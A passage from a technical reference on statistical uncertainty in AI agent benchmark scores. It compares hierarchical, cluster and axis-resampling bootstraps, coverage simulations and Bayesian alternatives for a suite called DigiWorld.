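Unlike the simulation, the real evaluation does not include every combination of axis values. A typical DigiWorld scenario has about 11,000 combinations. If D'Oro and colleagues run its 20 rollouts on 20 different configurations drawn at random, more than 99% of the combinations have no data.

Resampling the axes of such a sparse grid works badly. If an axis has ten values, a given value appears in about 65% of replicates. A configuration stays in a replicate only if the analyst draws its value on all four axes, which happens about 18% of the time. On average, a replicate would keep three or four of a scenario's 20 configurations, with large weights. About 4% of the time it would keep none, so around 15 of the 387 scenarios would have no data in a typical replicate. The analyst would need a rule for those scenarios, and the rule would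 affect the interval.

Some gaps are not random, because DigiWorld's automated checks exclude impossible combinations, such as a transfer of $200 from an account that holds $50. The excluded profiles may be systematically easier or harder than the rest. Owen's analysis takes the pattern of gaps as given and does not correct for any such difference, but an evaluator interested only in feasible configurations does not need to.

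Random sampling also removes much of the reason for resampling axes. If the claim is about the agent's average performance over DigiWorld's own pool of verified configurations, then 20 configurations drawn at random from a scenario's pool are independent draws from the right population, even if four of them happen to be dark. Resampling whole configurations is then correct, apart from the usual shrinkage.

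The axes need separate treatment only if their values stand for a wider population, such as themes that nobody has designed yet. For that case, Hounyo, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer another option in *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data*. They select cells so that no two share a row or column, and show that these cells behave as independent draws. In a grid of ten themes and ten profiles, each selection has ten configurations and uses every theme and profile once. They average several random selections and give a formula for the standard error, so no bootstrap is necessary.

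The paper's method discards information when the whole grid is available. If all the variation is independent noise, the average of a single selection of 10 configurations from a 10×10 grid has ten times the variance of the full average. This matters less for a benchmark, because the evaluator can choose the 10 configurations in advance and skip the other 90. The paper covers two axes, but the argument for independence also applies to four, as long as no two chosen configurations share a value on any axis.

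### Values shared between scenarios

Choosing configurations carefully within each scenario does not help with values that recur across scenarios. All the scenarios in a DigiWorld app draw on the same ten or so themes. If the dark theme makes the app's buttons harder to see, it may lower the agent's success rate in every scenario.

Nested resampling misses this because it draws themes separately for each scenario. One simulated scenario may get the dark theme three times while another never gets it, so the theme effects largely cancel out. In reality, a different set of themes would affect all the scenarios together.

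The error grows with how widely the effect is shared. Suppose each app in the simulated suite has three themes, whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are the same in all eight scenarios. These effects would contribute 0.75 points to the suite score's standard error, of which nested resampling would capture 0.21. The total standard error would rise only from 2.32 to 2.43 points. But if a dark theme had the same effect in all 15 apps, themes would contribute 2.9 points and the total would be 3.7. Again, theme effects belong in the standard error only if the claim extends to other themes.

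Owen and Eckles compared the lengths of 18 million Facebook comments by British and American users. Analysts could easily overlook the web link as a shared factor, but a typical comment shared its link with nearly 27,000 others and its author with only about seven. When Owen and Eckles resampled links as well as the people who posted and commented on them, the confidence intervals became much wider.

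It is unclear whether DigiWorld has strong shared effects. D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differ on a single axis. For Claude Opus 4.6, changing the theme shifted the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points, with a range from 5 points in one shopping app to 31 in the video app. These are absolute differences, so they include rollout noise and don't show whether a particular theme is consistently worse. An analyst with the raw results could check by averaging each theme's success rate over all the scenarios in an app.

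If the check shows a shared effect, the analyst can draw themes once per app in each replicate and use the same draw for every scenario. This treats scenarios and themes as crossed, which increases the inflation. With eight scenarios and three shared axes of three values each, the bootstrap would count noise 7.7 times.

### Alternatives to resampling the axes

A random-effects model avoids the inflation. The analyst estimates a separate variance for each axis, for the interactions and for the noise, then inserts these estimates into the formula for the variance of the score. McCullagh's unbiased estimate is the simplest version, and analysts usually set any negative component to zero.

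This approach is imprecise because each axis has few values. A standard deviation estimated from three themes is typically off by about half, and one estimated from ten by about a quarter. A simple additive model may also describe 0-or-1 outcomes poorly.

Fitting a model does not help if the analyst then resamples the fitted effects. McCullagh studied a scheme that splits the data into row effects, column effects and residuals, resamples each part and adds them together. It gives the same variance as resampling rows and columns, because the fitted effects already contain noise. Menzel found the same threefold overestimate for a similar scheme when the true row and column effects are zero.

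Owen also suggested correcting the row-and-column bootstrap variance by subtracting twice the ordinary bootstrap variance. This works for large grids, where noise counts three times in the row-and-column variance and once in the ordinary variance. It fails for a 3×3 grid, where those multipliers are 1.78 and 0.89, so the corrected variance is zero on average if all the variation is noise.

Some analysts resample only one of the crossed factors. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* includes every random effect in the fitted model but bootstraps only the one with the most levels, because resampling several factors made its intervals too wide. In the paper's simulations, resampling only that factor kept coverage at or above the nominal level.

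For DigiWorld, the equivalent is the cluster bootstrap of whole scenarios. It doesn't need a complete grid, and it counts noise only once, however many axes there are. With the correction for shrinkage, its expected variance is right for the simulated suite if axis effects are independent between scenarios. It still misses effects shared across scenarios, which the analyst would have to estimate separately to make claims about new themes or profiles.

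## How was coverage tested on DigiWorld, and what did the test show?

D'Oro and colleagues tested their bootstrap on simulated suites for which they chose the true score, because an evaluator who runs DigiWorld once can't check whether the resulting interval contains the agent's true score. In their main test, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled only rollouts, and 95% of the time when it also resampled configurations and scenarios.

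The test provides good evidence that scenarios need resampling if the claim extends to new scenarios. It provides much less evidence about the lower layers. The predictions and recalculations below are original to this reference unless a source is named.

### How a coverage simulation works

For a suite with DigiWorld's layers, the simulation goes like this:

1. Choose a true success rate for each app. The average of these rates is the target.
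2. Draw a random effect for every scenario and every configuration, and add them to the app's rate to get a success probability for each configuration.
3. Simulate the rollouts by drawing a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the suite score from the simulated rollouts, and build an interval with each method under test.
5. Record a hit for each interval that contains the target.
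6. Repeat from step 2 many times. A method's coverage is its share of hits.

Suppose the true score is 41.0%, but the scenarios drawn in one experiment are slightly easier than average and the observed score is 43.1%. With the standard errors calculated earlier, resampling only rollouts would give an interval from about 42.4% to 43.8%, which misses the true score. Resampling the full hierarchy would give an interval from about 38.5% to 47.7%, which contains it.

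The simulation has to draw new scenario effects each time. If it kept the same scenarios and only simulated new rollouts, it would test coverage for those particular scenarios, and a narrow interval could have good coverage.

### The main test

The main test uses the reduced DigiWorld from the earlier calculations, with 8 scenarios in each of 15 apps and standard deviations of 0.25 for scenario effects and 0.05 for configuration effects. The app rates come from a mid-range model's results on DigiWorld. D'Oro and colleagues ran 200 independent experiments, with 500 bootstrap replicates for each interval.

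| Layers resampled | Reported coverage | Hits in 200 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% | 34 |
| Rollouts, configurations | 56% | 112 |
| Rollouts, configurations, scenarios | 95% | 190 |

The paper mentions five methods, the Wald interval and four cumulative bootstrap variants, but its text gives coverage for only these three variants. In a 2026 conference talk, D'Oro showed the same three figures and described the rollouts-only coverage as "17% or 20%".

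D'Oro and colleagues conclude that each level of the hierarchy captures real uncertainty that simpler methods miss. This is clearly true of scenarios in this simulation, which produce 97% of the true variance. But configurations produce only about 0.1%, so it is odd that resampling them more than triples the coverage.

### Predicted and reported coverage

The variance formulas from the previous two sections give the standard error that each bootstrap should produce, which is enough to predict its coverage. If the suite score roughly follows a bell curve around the target, then

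coverage ≈ 2Φ(1.96 × k) − 1

where k is the bootstrap's standard error divided by the true one, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With k = 1, the result is 95%. Resampling only rollouts gives a standard error of 0.33 points against a true value of 2.32, so k is 0.143 and the predicted coverage is 22%.

The next table compares the predictions with the reported results. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval for each reported figure, to account for the limited number of experiments. The predictions assume that the program resamples the lower levels separately for each copy of a scenario or configuration.

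| Layers resampled | Predicted | Reported | Range for simulation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 22% | 17% | 12–23% |
| Rollouts, whole configurations | 34% | – | – |
| Rollouts, each axis separately | 53% | 56% | 49–63% |
| Rollouts, whole configurations, scenarios | 94% | – | – |
| Rollouts, each axis separately, scenarios | 95% | 95% | 91–97% |
| Scenarios only (cluster bootstrap) | 93% | – | – |

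All three reported figures are compatible with the predictions for the method D'Oro and colleagues describe, which resamples each axis separately. If the method drew whole configurations instead, the formula would predict 34%, which is not compatible with the reported 56%.

The reported results omit the cluster bootstrap, a significant gap because the method's predicted coverage of 93% is close to the full hierarchy's. The small-sample correction described earlier would raise that predicted coverage to about 95%. The cumulative variants start with rollouts and add scenarios last, so they cannot show whether resampling scenarios alone would have been enough.

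### Why adding configurations raised coverage to 56%

Most of the increase from 17% to 56% seems to occur because the bootstrap of axes and rollouts counts rollout noise repeatedly, as described in the previous section. In this simulation, it counts the rollout variance 4.3 times.

To separate this from real configuration effects, we can set those effects to zero and predict the coverage again. The predicted coverage falls only from 53% to 52%. A method that counted the configuration variance and the rollout variance exactly once each would have only 27% coverage, because it would still leave out the differences between scenarios.

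Repeated noise widens the interval, and a wider interval contains the target more often whatever widened it, so the 56% is not evidence that varied themes or data profiles contribute much uncertainty in this suite. The configurations might matter more in a real evaluation, but a simulation that sets their effects at 0.05 can't show that.

### Why the full hierarchy reached 95%

Shrinkage lowers the full hierarchy's estimate of the total variance by 12%, and repeated counting raises it by 13%, so the two effects nearly cancel.

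The 95% coverage is partly a coincidence of the chosen suite, though coverage would not be terrible under the two other settings considered here. If the scenario effects had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.25 and nothing else changed, the repeated counting would outweigh the shrinkage, and predicted coverage would be about 99%. If each app had only four scenarios and the standard deviation stayed at 0.25, the shrinkage would outweigh the repeated counting, and predicted coverage would be about 93%.

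The predicted coverage also depends on whether the code reused lower-level draws for different scenarios and configurations. The previous section described signs that the paper's appendix simulation did. If the main test did too, the formulas predict coverage of 63% without resampling scenarios and 97% with it. The reported 56% and 95% fit fresh draws somewhat better, but the differences are too small to settle whether the test reused draws.

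### How precise is a test with 200 experiments?

Coverage from a simulation is itself an estimate. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, give its standard error as

√(coverage × (1 − coverage) / number of experiments)

For 95% coverage and 200 experiments, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 3 points either way. The margin is about 7 points for the 56% figure and about 5 points for the 17% figure. D'Oro's less precise "17% or 20%" is well within that 5-point margin.

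This precision is more than enough to show that resampling only rollouts fails for new scenarios. It is too coarse to distinguish 93% coverage from 95%, an expected difference of only four hits in 200. By Morris and colleagues' calculation, reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 experiments at 95% coverage, or 10,000 if coverage might be as low as 50%.

Applying both methods to the same simulated suites would make the comparison of their coverage more precise. The two intervals would usually both contain the true value or both miss it, so most of the random variation would cancel out.

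In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied language models' answers to programming problems and simulated 1,000 data sets for each of three models. Resampling problems and then runs gave coverage between 94.9% and 95.6%, while resampling only problems gave between 93.5% and 94.8%. Differences this small would be very hard to detect with 200 experiments.

D'Oro and colleagues don't report the simulation error, but this omission is common. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from a 2015 volume of a medical statistics journal, and 93 did not mention simulation error. Of the 87 that reported the number of repetitions, only four justified it.

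### Where the noise settings came from

A simulation is realistic only if its variance components are. D'Oro and colleagues estimated them from DigiWorld evaluations, where the observed differences between scenarios include some rollout noise. To remove it, an analyst subtracts the noise variance from the observed variance and takes the square root:

corrected standard deviation = √(observed variance − noise variance)

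The observed standard deviation of success rates across scenarios was about 0.39. Each rate was an average of about 57 outcomes, so D'Oro and colleagues describe the figure as "only slightly inflated" by rollout noise. But they reduce it to 0.25, a large correction.

Noise is too small to explain that reduction. The variance of a single 0-or-1 outcome is at most 0.25, so the noise variance of an average of 57 is at most 0.25/57, or 0.0044. Subtracting this from 0.39² gives a corrected standard deviation of about 0.38. If outcomes from the same configuration are so closely related that each scenario effectively has only about 19 independent outcomes, the result is still about 0.37. Subtracting the noise for three outcomes instead of 57 would give about 0.27, so the paper may have used the wrong number of outcomes.

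The configuration estimate of 0.05 has a different problem, which is that the correction can't have produced it. The observed standard deviation between configurations in the same scenario was about 0.19, but D'Oro and colleagues put the expected rollout noise, which should be only part of that total, at about 0.28. Subtracting the variances gives a negative number, which has no real square root. The 0.05 may simply be a small number chosen to represent "almost nothing".

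The expected noise is probably too high because it was calculated as if every scenario had the average success rate. If the agent succeeds 41% of the time, the noise in an average of three rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.28. At a 5% success rate, it is only 0.13. So an agent that nearly always fails some scenarios and nearly always completes others has much less rollout noise than one that succeeds at the average rate in every scenario.

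The real results are consistent with that picture, since almost every configuration had either all successes or all failures. If the agent attempted each configuration three times, rollouts of the same configuration nearly always have the same outcome, and most of the 0.19 is a real configuration effect. But the paper gives inconsistent numbers of attempts: three rollouts per configuration in its calibration, 20 per configuration in its evaluation protocol, and 20 per scenario in its cost estimate. At 20 per scenario, three models would produce 23,220 rollouts, not many more than the roughly 19,500 configurations in the data. Most configurations might then have had only one rollout, which can't give a mixed result. In that case, the data can't separate configuration effects from rollout noise.

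### What a larger scenario spread would change

If the scenario standard deviation were 0.38, and rollout noise were reduced to keep the total variance of outcomes the same, the true standard error of the simulated score would be about 3.5 points instead of 2.3. Predicted coverage would be 10% for rollouts only, 27% after adding the axes and just under 94% for the full hierarchy. This would strengthen the main conclusion, because leaving out scenarios would be an even bigger mistake. Resampling configurations would help much less than in the published test.

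The correction also affects the estimated margin of error for the real benchmark. This reference used 0.25 to estimate a margin of 2.7 points for the full DigiWorld suite with its apps fixed. With 0.38, the margin would be about 4.1 points. An evaluator with the actual results doesn't need to choose between these figures, because a bootstrap that resamples scenarios uses the observed differences between scenarios.

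Bell-shaped scenario effects can also push a success probability below 0 or above 1, and D'Oro and colleagues do not say what their simulation does in such cases. An obvious fix, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, would raise the average by about 4 points in an app with a true rate of 0.16, and the whole suite score by roughly 1 point.

If the target remained the average of the original app rates, the intervals would centre about 1 point too high. Intervals of exactly the right width would then cover the target about 92% of the time. When the settings don't give the target directly, Morris and colleagues recommend estimating it from a very large simulated data set. They also suggest calculating how often the intervals contain the average estimate instead of the target, which shows whether poor coverage comes from the intervals' position or their width.

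### The appendix simulation

D'Oro and colleagues also report simulations with ten scenarios per app and much smaller differences between scenarios. In the version with identical scenarios and configurations, whose interval widths appeared in the previous section, the full hierarchy has 100% coverage because its intervals are nearly four times too wide. Resampling only rollouts gives 86% coverage. This method omits no real source of variance in this case, and its coverage is below 95% mainly because of shrinkage, which by itself would reduce coverage to 89%.

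In a second version, the scenario effects have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the configuration effects 0.03. Coverage falls to 60% when only rollouts are resampled, exactly as the variance formula predicts. Resampling the full hierarchy again gives 100% coverage, with intervals 6.5 points wide.

| Full hierarchy, scenario spread of 0.08 | Interval width (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct width | 3.0 |
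| Predicted, whole configurations | 3.5 |
| Predicted, each axis separately, fresh draws | 4.4 |
| Predicted, each axis separately, shared draws | 6.4 |
| Reported | 6.5 |

The reported intervals are more than twice the correct width, although the nested formula predicts intervals only slightly too wide. Resampling the axes separately explains part of the excess width, and sharing draws between scenarios and configurations would explain nearly all the rest.

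Morris and colleagues note that Neyman's original definition required exactly 95% of intervals to contain the truth, while a weaker definition requires at least 95%. With 100% coverage, the full hierarchy meets only the weaker one. Its intervals are as wide as correct intervals would be for a suite with about a fifth as many scenarios, so the evaluator loses most of the precision that the extra scenarios should provide. A simulation should therefore report width as well as coverage, but the paper's text gives only coverage for the main test.

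### The same interval can pass or fail

The 17% coverage of the rollouts-only intervals is for the new-scenario target. The same intervals can have far better coverage for the same-suite target.

The next table gives predictions for the main simulated suite under both targets. The pooled interval treats all 9,720 rollouts as independent coin flips. The corrected rollout bootstrap removes the shrinkage caused by having only three rollouts.

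| Method | New scenarios | Same scenarios and configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Wald interval | 33% | 98% |
| Rollouts only | 22% | 89% |
| Rollouts only, corrected | 27% | 95% |
| Full hierarchy, each axis separately | 95% | 100% |

For the same-suite target, resampling only rollouts is the right approach, apart from the shrinkage. The full hierarchy gives intervals more than five times too wide for this target. The pooled interval is wrong for both targets because it treats differences in difficulty as coin-flip noise. It is far too narrow for new scenarios and about 23% too wide for the same scenarios.

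To test this dependence, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a site with automatic marking, and used five runs per problem with each of two prompts. They then drew a success probability for each problem from a distribution fitted to one of three models, and simulated five runs. They checked each interval against both the average for all such problems and the average for the 99 problems in that simulated data set.

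| Simulated model | Runs only, new problems | Runs only, same problems | Problems and runs, new problems | Problems and runs, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5% | 90.5% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.8% | 89.7% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 10.8% | 86.3% | 95.2% | 100% |

The same runs-only intervals cover the target 11% to 46% of the time in one case and 86% to 91% in the other. The contrast is greatest for Qwen-Turbo, which has the most consistent results. They hardly vary from run to run, so the intervals are very narrow, but the model still succeeds on some problems and fails on others.

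With five runs, shrinkage alone would reduce coverage for the same problems to about 92%. Coverage for Qwen-Turbo was lower, at 86%, probably because few problems had mixed results. The estimate of run noise depends on those few problems, so it varies a lot between data sets. Correcting the shrinkage raised coverage to 91.3%, still short of 95%. DigiWorld's results could have the same problem, since mixed results were rare there too.

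### What a stronger test would vary

D'Oro and colleagues' main test uses one set of conditions. Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together where possible, because the effect of one can depend on another. For DigiWorld, the most useful factors would be:

- the spread between scenarios, from almost none to about 0.40, combined with anything from four to several dozen scenarios per app;
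- the split between configuration effects and rollout noise, including the case where repeated attempts at a configuration almost always agree;
- the way configurations are chosen, with random draws from a large pool as well as complete grids;
- effects that several scenarios share, such as a theme that makes every task in an app harder.

The last of these could matter a lot. In the previous section's example, where all 15 apps share theme effects, the full hierarchy's coverage for claims about new themes would fall from 95% to about 78%. The published simulation can't show this drop if it draws every configuration effect independently.

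The simulated apps should also have DigiWorld's actual numbers of scenarios, from 14 to 58, instead of eight each. The researchers could draw each app's simulated scenarios from the observed success rates of the 387 scenarios, instead of drawing scenario effects from a bell curve. This would keep all probabilities between 0 and 1 and preserve the large number of scenarios that agents almost always pass or fail. The observed rates contain some rollout noise, but it would be small with about 57 outcomes per scenario.

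Morris and colleagues also advise including every serious competing method. Here, those include at least the cluster bootstrap of whole scenarios, with and without the small-sample correction, and a version of the hierarchical bootstrap that draws whole configurations. Each method should be tested on the same simulated suites and against both targets. With 1,900 experiments and 500 replicates, the full hierarchical bootstrap would need about 9 billion random draws for each set of conditions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

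## Do other simulations favour resampling every layer or only the top one?

The DigiWorld test did not include the cluster bootstrap, but researchers in three other fields have compared it with the hierarchical bootstrap. Their recommendations differ. A study of blood tests on pigs leans towards the cluster bootstrap, while one on the running times of computer programs recommends resampling every layer. A third, on texts grouped by author, favours the cluster bootstrap when there are roughly three texts per author and the hierarchical bootstrap when there are roughly 30.

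Most of the conflict comes from differences in the data. The studies differed in how many top-level units (pigs, compiled programs or authors) they had, how many observations each unit had, and how closely the observations within a unit agreed. The predictions below are this reference's own calculations from the variance formulas derived earlier.

### How much width the lower layer adds

In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues simulated 100 pigs with six blood samples each. Their statistic was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a sample from an infected pig gives a higher reading than one from an uninfected pig. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each setting and computed each interval from 1,000 resamples.

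The next table gives coverage, with interval width in brackets, for a true AUC of 0.91 and pigs whose infection status stays the same. The correlation is the share of a single reading's variance that comes from differences between pigs.

| Correlation within a pig | Ordinary bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.6% (0.0454) | 94.2% (0.0465) | 98.9% (0.0625) |
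| 0.45 | 75.1% (0.0452) | 93.7% (0.0750) | 95.2% (0.0822) |
| 0.98 | 55.2% (0.0449) | 94.3% (0.1095) | 94.6% (0.1098) |

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single readings regardless of pig, fails badly when readings from the same pig are correlated. The other two methods performed well in all 12 of the study's settings, with coverage between 93.7% and 94.7% for the cluster bootstrap and between 94.2% and 99.2% for the hierarchical bootstrap.

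Pang and colleagues say the hierarchical bootstrap gives better coverage. That seems too generous for the first row, where its nominal 95% interval covers the target 99% of the time because it is 34% wider than the cluster bootstrap's. They also suggest that the cluster bootstrap might be preferable in practice because it is faster and more precise.

A short formula predicts the difference in width. With many top-level units, n observations in each and a correlation of ρ, the hierarchical interval for an average should be wider than the cluster interval by a factor of about

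√(1 + (1 − 1/n)(1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The fraction is the noise that the bootstrap counts a second time, relative to the total variance. For six readings per pig, the formula predicts extra width of 32%, 7% and 0.1% at the three correlations. The reported figures are 34%, 10% and 0.3%, which are close given that an AUC isn't a simple average.

So the choice between the two methods matters most when each unit has only a few, nearly independent observations. The methods can also differ on real data. When Pang and colleagues analysed 364 samples from 72 pigs, the hierarchical interval was 31% wider than the cluster interval.

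### When there are few top-level units

With 100 pigs, the cluster bootstrap's coverage is only slightly too low. As with resampling apps, the shortfall grows when there are fewer units. For normally distributed units, the predicted coverage is 94.6% with 100 units and 93% with 20.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin simulated a text classifier with an average accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy varied between authors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives a correlation of about 0.11 between results for texts by the same author. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 authors, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per author, and repeated every condition 1,000 times.

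The next table shows coverage for 20 authors with about 30 texts each. Both bootstraps include a pseudo-count adjustment, explained below. The Agresti–Coull interval is closely related to the Wilson interval.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and corrected degrees of freedom | 94.7% |

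An Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the authors altogether covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time in samples of this kind.

The hierarchical bootstrap does well here, but apparently by coincidence. With 20 authors, the cluster interval needs to be about 10% wider to reach 95% coverage. The hierarchical bootstrap counts the noise between an author's texts twice, which adds about 10%. The two amounts are unrelated, because the first depends on the number of authors and the second on the number of texts per author and their correlation.

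If each author had written 300 texts, the second round of resampling would add only about 1%, and coverage would fall back to roughly 93%. With three texts per author it adds about 22%, which is too much. This fits Anglin's results for the smaller samples, where coverage stayed near 95% with the adjusted cluster bootstrap and was consistently above 95% with the adjusted hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin's recommendation to choose a method by the number of texts is sound for these simulations but isn't a general rule.

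With five authors, the cluster interval would need to be 58% wider, far more than a second round of resampling can add. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is more cautious about small samples, warning researchers against bootstrap intervals for any evaluation with fewer than 100 items.

### Adding imaginary observations

The pseudo-count adjustment adds the imaginary success and failure mentioned earlier, so that the results are not all alike. Anglin found that without it, the percentile bootstrap interval covered the true accuracy in only 38% of samples when a classifier was right 95% of the time and each sample had ten independent texts.

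If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 texts right, the adjusted bootstrap adds one success and one failure, then draws from the resulting 21 successes and one failure. The interval runs from about 0.86 to 1. In Anglin's simulations with independent texts, this adjustment brought coverage to about 95% or above at every sample size. Adding two successes and two failures pulls the interval too far towards 50%, and coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% when true accuracy was high.

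For grouped texts, the adjustment helps most when there are very few authors. With 600 real texts, the imaginary author's two texts have almost no weight, which may be why the adjusted cluster bootstrap still reached only 91.7%.

### What a false-alarm test can't show

Kalibera and Jones favour resampling every layer. They measured programs running on Mono, a software platform, and their data had three layers: 150 builds of the platform, 100 runs of each program per build, and between 64 and 512 measurements per run. Builds from identical source code can differ in speed, for instance because the compiler arranges the program differently in memory.

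They were testing a piece of existing advice. Ren and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data*, and Davison and Hinkley's textbook suggest that resampling only the higher layers is sometimes better. Kalibera and Jones therefore compared four schemes:

- resampling builds, runs and measurements;
- resampling builds and runs;
- resampling builds only;
- pooling all the measurements and ignoring the layers.

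They used each scheme to compare a system with itself, so any reported difference in speed was a false alarm. On a program that computes Fourier transforms, the three layered schemes performed about equally, and pooling did far worse. An evaluator who ignores differences below 2% would need 35 builds to keep false alarms at 5% with pooling, but only three when resampling every layer.

For a network program, resampling every layer produced slightly fewer false alarms than resampling builds alone, but Kalibera and Jones call the practical difference negligible. They conclude that resampling every layer "seems as good a choice as any".

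A false-alarm test favours wide intervals, however, because a wide interval rarely excludes the value for "no difference". Kalibera and Jones acknowledge that, in the extreme, a method that reported a change of 0% plus or minus 0.5% whatever the data would get a perfect score.

They therefore also ran a coverage test, using simulated systems with a true speed difference of 5% and variances taken from the real programs. The test included the bootstrap that resamples every layer, but not the one that resamples only builds. For the Fourier programs, coverage was too low with few builds and approached 95% as builds were added. For the other programs, it was already about 95% with three builds and rose to 98–99% with 50.

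The excess arises because the full bootstrap counts measurement noise three times. In the network programs, builds differ in speed by less than 1%, while single measurements vary by 20% to 40%, so much of the variation between build averages is measurement noise. With 100 runs per build and 100 measurements per run, the variance formulas predict coverage of 98% to nearly 100% for the non-Fourier programs and 95% to 96% for the Fourier ones. With 50 builds, resampling only the builds should give coverage between 94% and 95% for all of them.

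The evidence for resampling every layer is therefore weak, but the study clearly shows that the top layer must be included. When the simulated evaluator used a single build of each system and ran the Fourier program 100 times, nearly 60% of the comparisons were false alarms. More runs increased the false alarm rate because they narrowed the interval around the speed of a single build.

*Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020), by Saravanan, Berman and Sober, is another common reference for the method and the source of the earlier quiet songbird example. Pang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method outperforms traditional statistical tests, and Anglin cites it to support the claim that the method is more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. Neither point is a reason to prefer the hierarchical bootstrap for a suite score. The cluster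 bootstrap can also outperform a test that ignores the layers.

### Intervals from a formula

For a plain average, a formula can replace the bootstrap and correct for a small number of units directly. The version that Anglin tested starts from the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

effective sample size = number of observations / design effect

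With 20 authors, 30 texts each and a correlation of 0.11, the design effect is 4.2, so the 600 texts give about as much information as 142 independent ones.

The other correction concerns degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread between units. Here that is 20 authors minus 1, or 19. The t multiplier for 19 degrees of freedom is 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the analyst multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/2.09)², reducing it to about 125. The analyst then uses 125 in place of 600 in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. For an observed accuracy of 90%, the Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 94.1%, compared with 87.3% to 92.2% without the adjustments.

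These intervals correct the actual problem, and in the 20-author example they had the same 94.7% coverage as the hierarchical bootstrap. They were also narrower when the correlation was below about 0.09, where Anglin's hierarchical intervals extended roughly 2 percentage points further on each side. With fewer than ten authors and 30 texts each, though, the adjusted Agresti–Coull interval was wider than the alternatives.

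In a suite with fixed apps, the degrees of freedom are the number of scenarios minus the number of apps. The simulated DigiWorld suite has 120 − 15 = 105, so its multiplier is 1.98, which makes almost no difference. Its effective sample size is 450 independent coin flips, as calculated earlier. At a score of 41%, the adjusted Wilson interval has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 4.5 from the simple formula. The adjustment would matter more for an agent with a score near 0% or 100%.

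Using too few degrees of freedom can make an interval too wide. Kalibera and Jones also tested a formula-based interval for the ratio of two systems' speeds, and it had about 99% coverage with three builds of each system. They used a t multiplier of 4.30, which is for the two degrees of freedom from one system. Two equally variable systems with three builds each provide about four degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is 2.78. Using 4.30 instead gives a predicted coverage of 98.7%. With the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, they found about 88% coverage, also as predicted. The coverage of both versions approached 95% as they added builds.

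Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a similar formula for AI agents. They illustrate it on a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula gives a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, while pooling the 400 attempts gives 2.5.

The illustration also shows how uncertain a standard error can be. The true value for a benchmark of this kind is 6.8 points, so the correct formula gave an estimate 8% too high on this data set, which is an ordinary error with 20 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu extend the formula to higher layers by treating the members of each one as a sample. For DigiWorld, that would make the apps a random layer, so the standard error would apply to new apps.

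### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the layers together. For a suite like DigiWorld, a typical version is

log-odds of success = app level + scenario effect + configuration effect

The analyst assumes that the scenario effects and the configuration effects each follow a bell curve with its own unknown standard deviation. The analyst also gives each unknown a prior, which describes how plausible its possible values are before anyone looks at the data.

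The data then narrow these ranges. If two rollouts of the same scenario agree much more often than rollouts of different scenarios, only a large scenario standard deviation fits the data. Any extra agreement between rollouts of the same configuration, compared with rollouts of different configurations in the same scenario, is evidence about the configuration effects. If each configuration has a single rollout, that evidence doesn't exist and the prior largely determines the answer.

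According to *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018), researchers can rarely calculate the result of such a model directly, so they usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo. It generates thousands of combinations of values for the unknowns, and combinations that better fit the data and the prior appear more often. For the new-scenario target, the analyst simulates new scenarios and configurations from each combination and computes the suite score. The interval is the middle 95% of those scores.

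The model also pulls estimates based on few rollouts towards the average. Suppose an agent fails all three rollouts of a scenario in an app where its average success rate is 41%. A simplified calculation on the success-rate scale, using the DigiWorld variances and ignoring configuration effects, gives the scenario's own result a weight of 54% and estimates its success rate at 19%. With 81 rollouts, the weight would be 97%.

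*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares a Bayesian model with naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items and the cluster bootstrap. It covers question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the layers gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with less data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

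This is an advantage for anyone estimating such effects from a small evaluation. It is weaker evidence about intervals, because a stable estimate can still be wrong. When a model pulls results towards an average, its estimates tend to change less as data are removed, whether or not its 95% intervals have 95% coverage. The advantage may also be smaller for a suite score, because pulling scenarios towards their app's average leaves that average nearly unchanged when every scenario in the app has the same number of rollouts.

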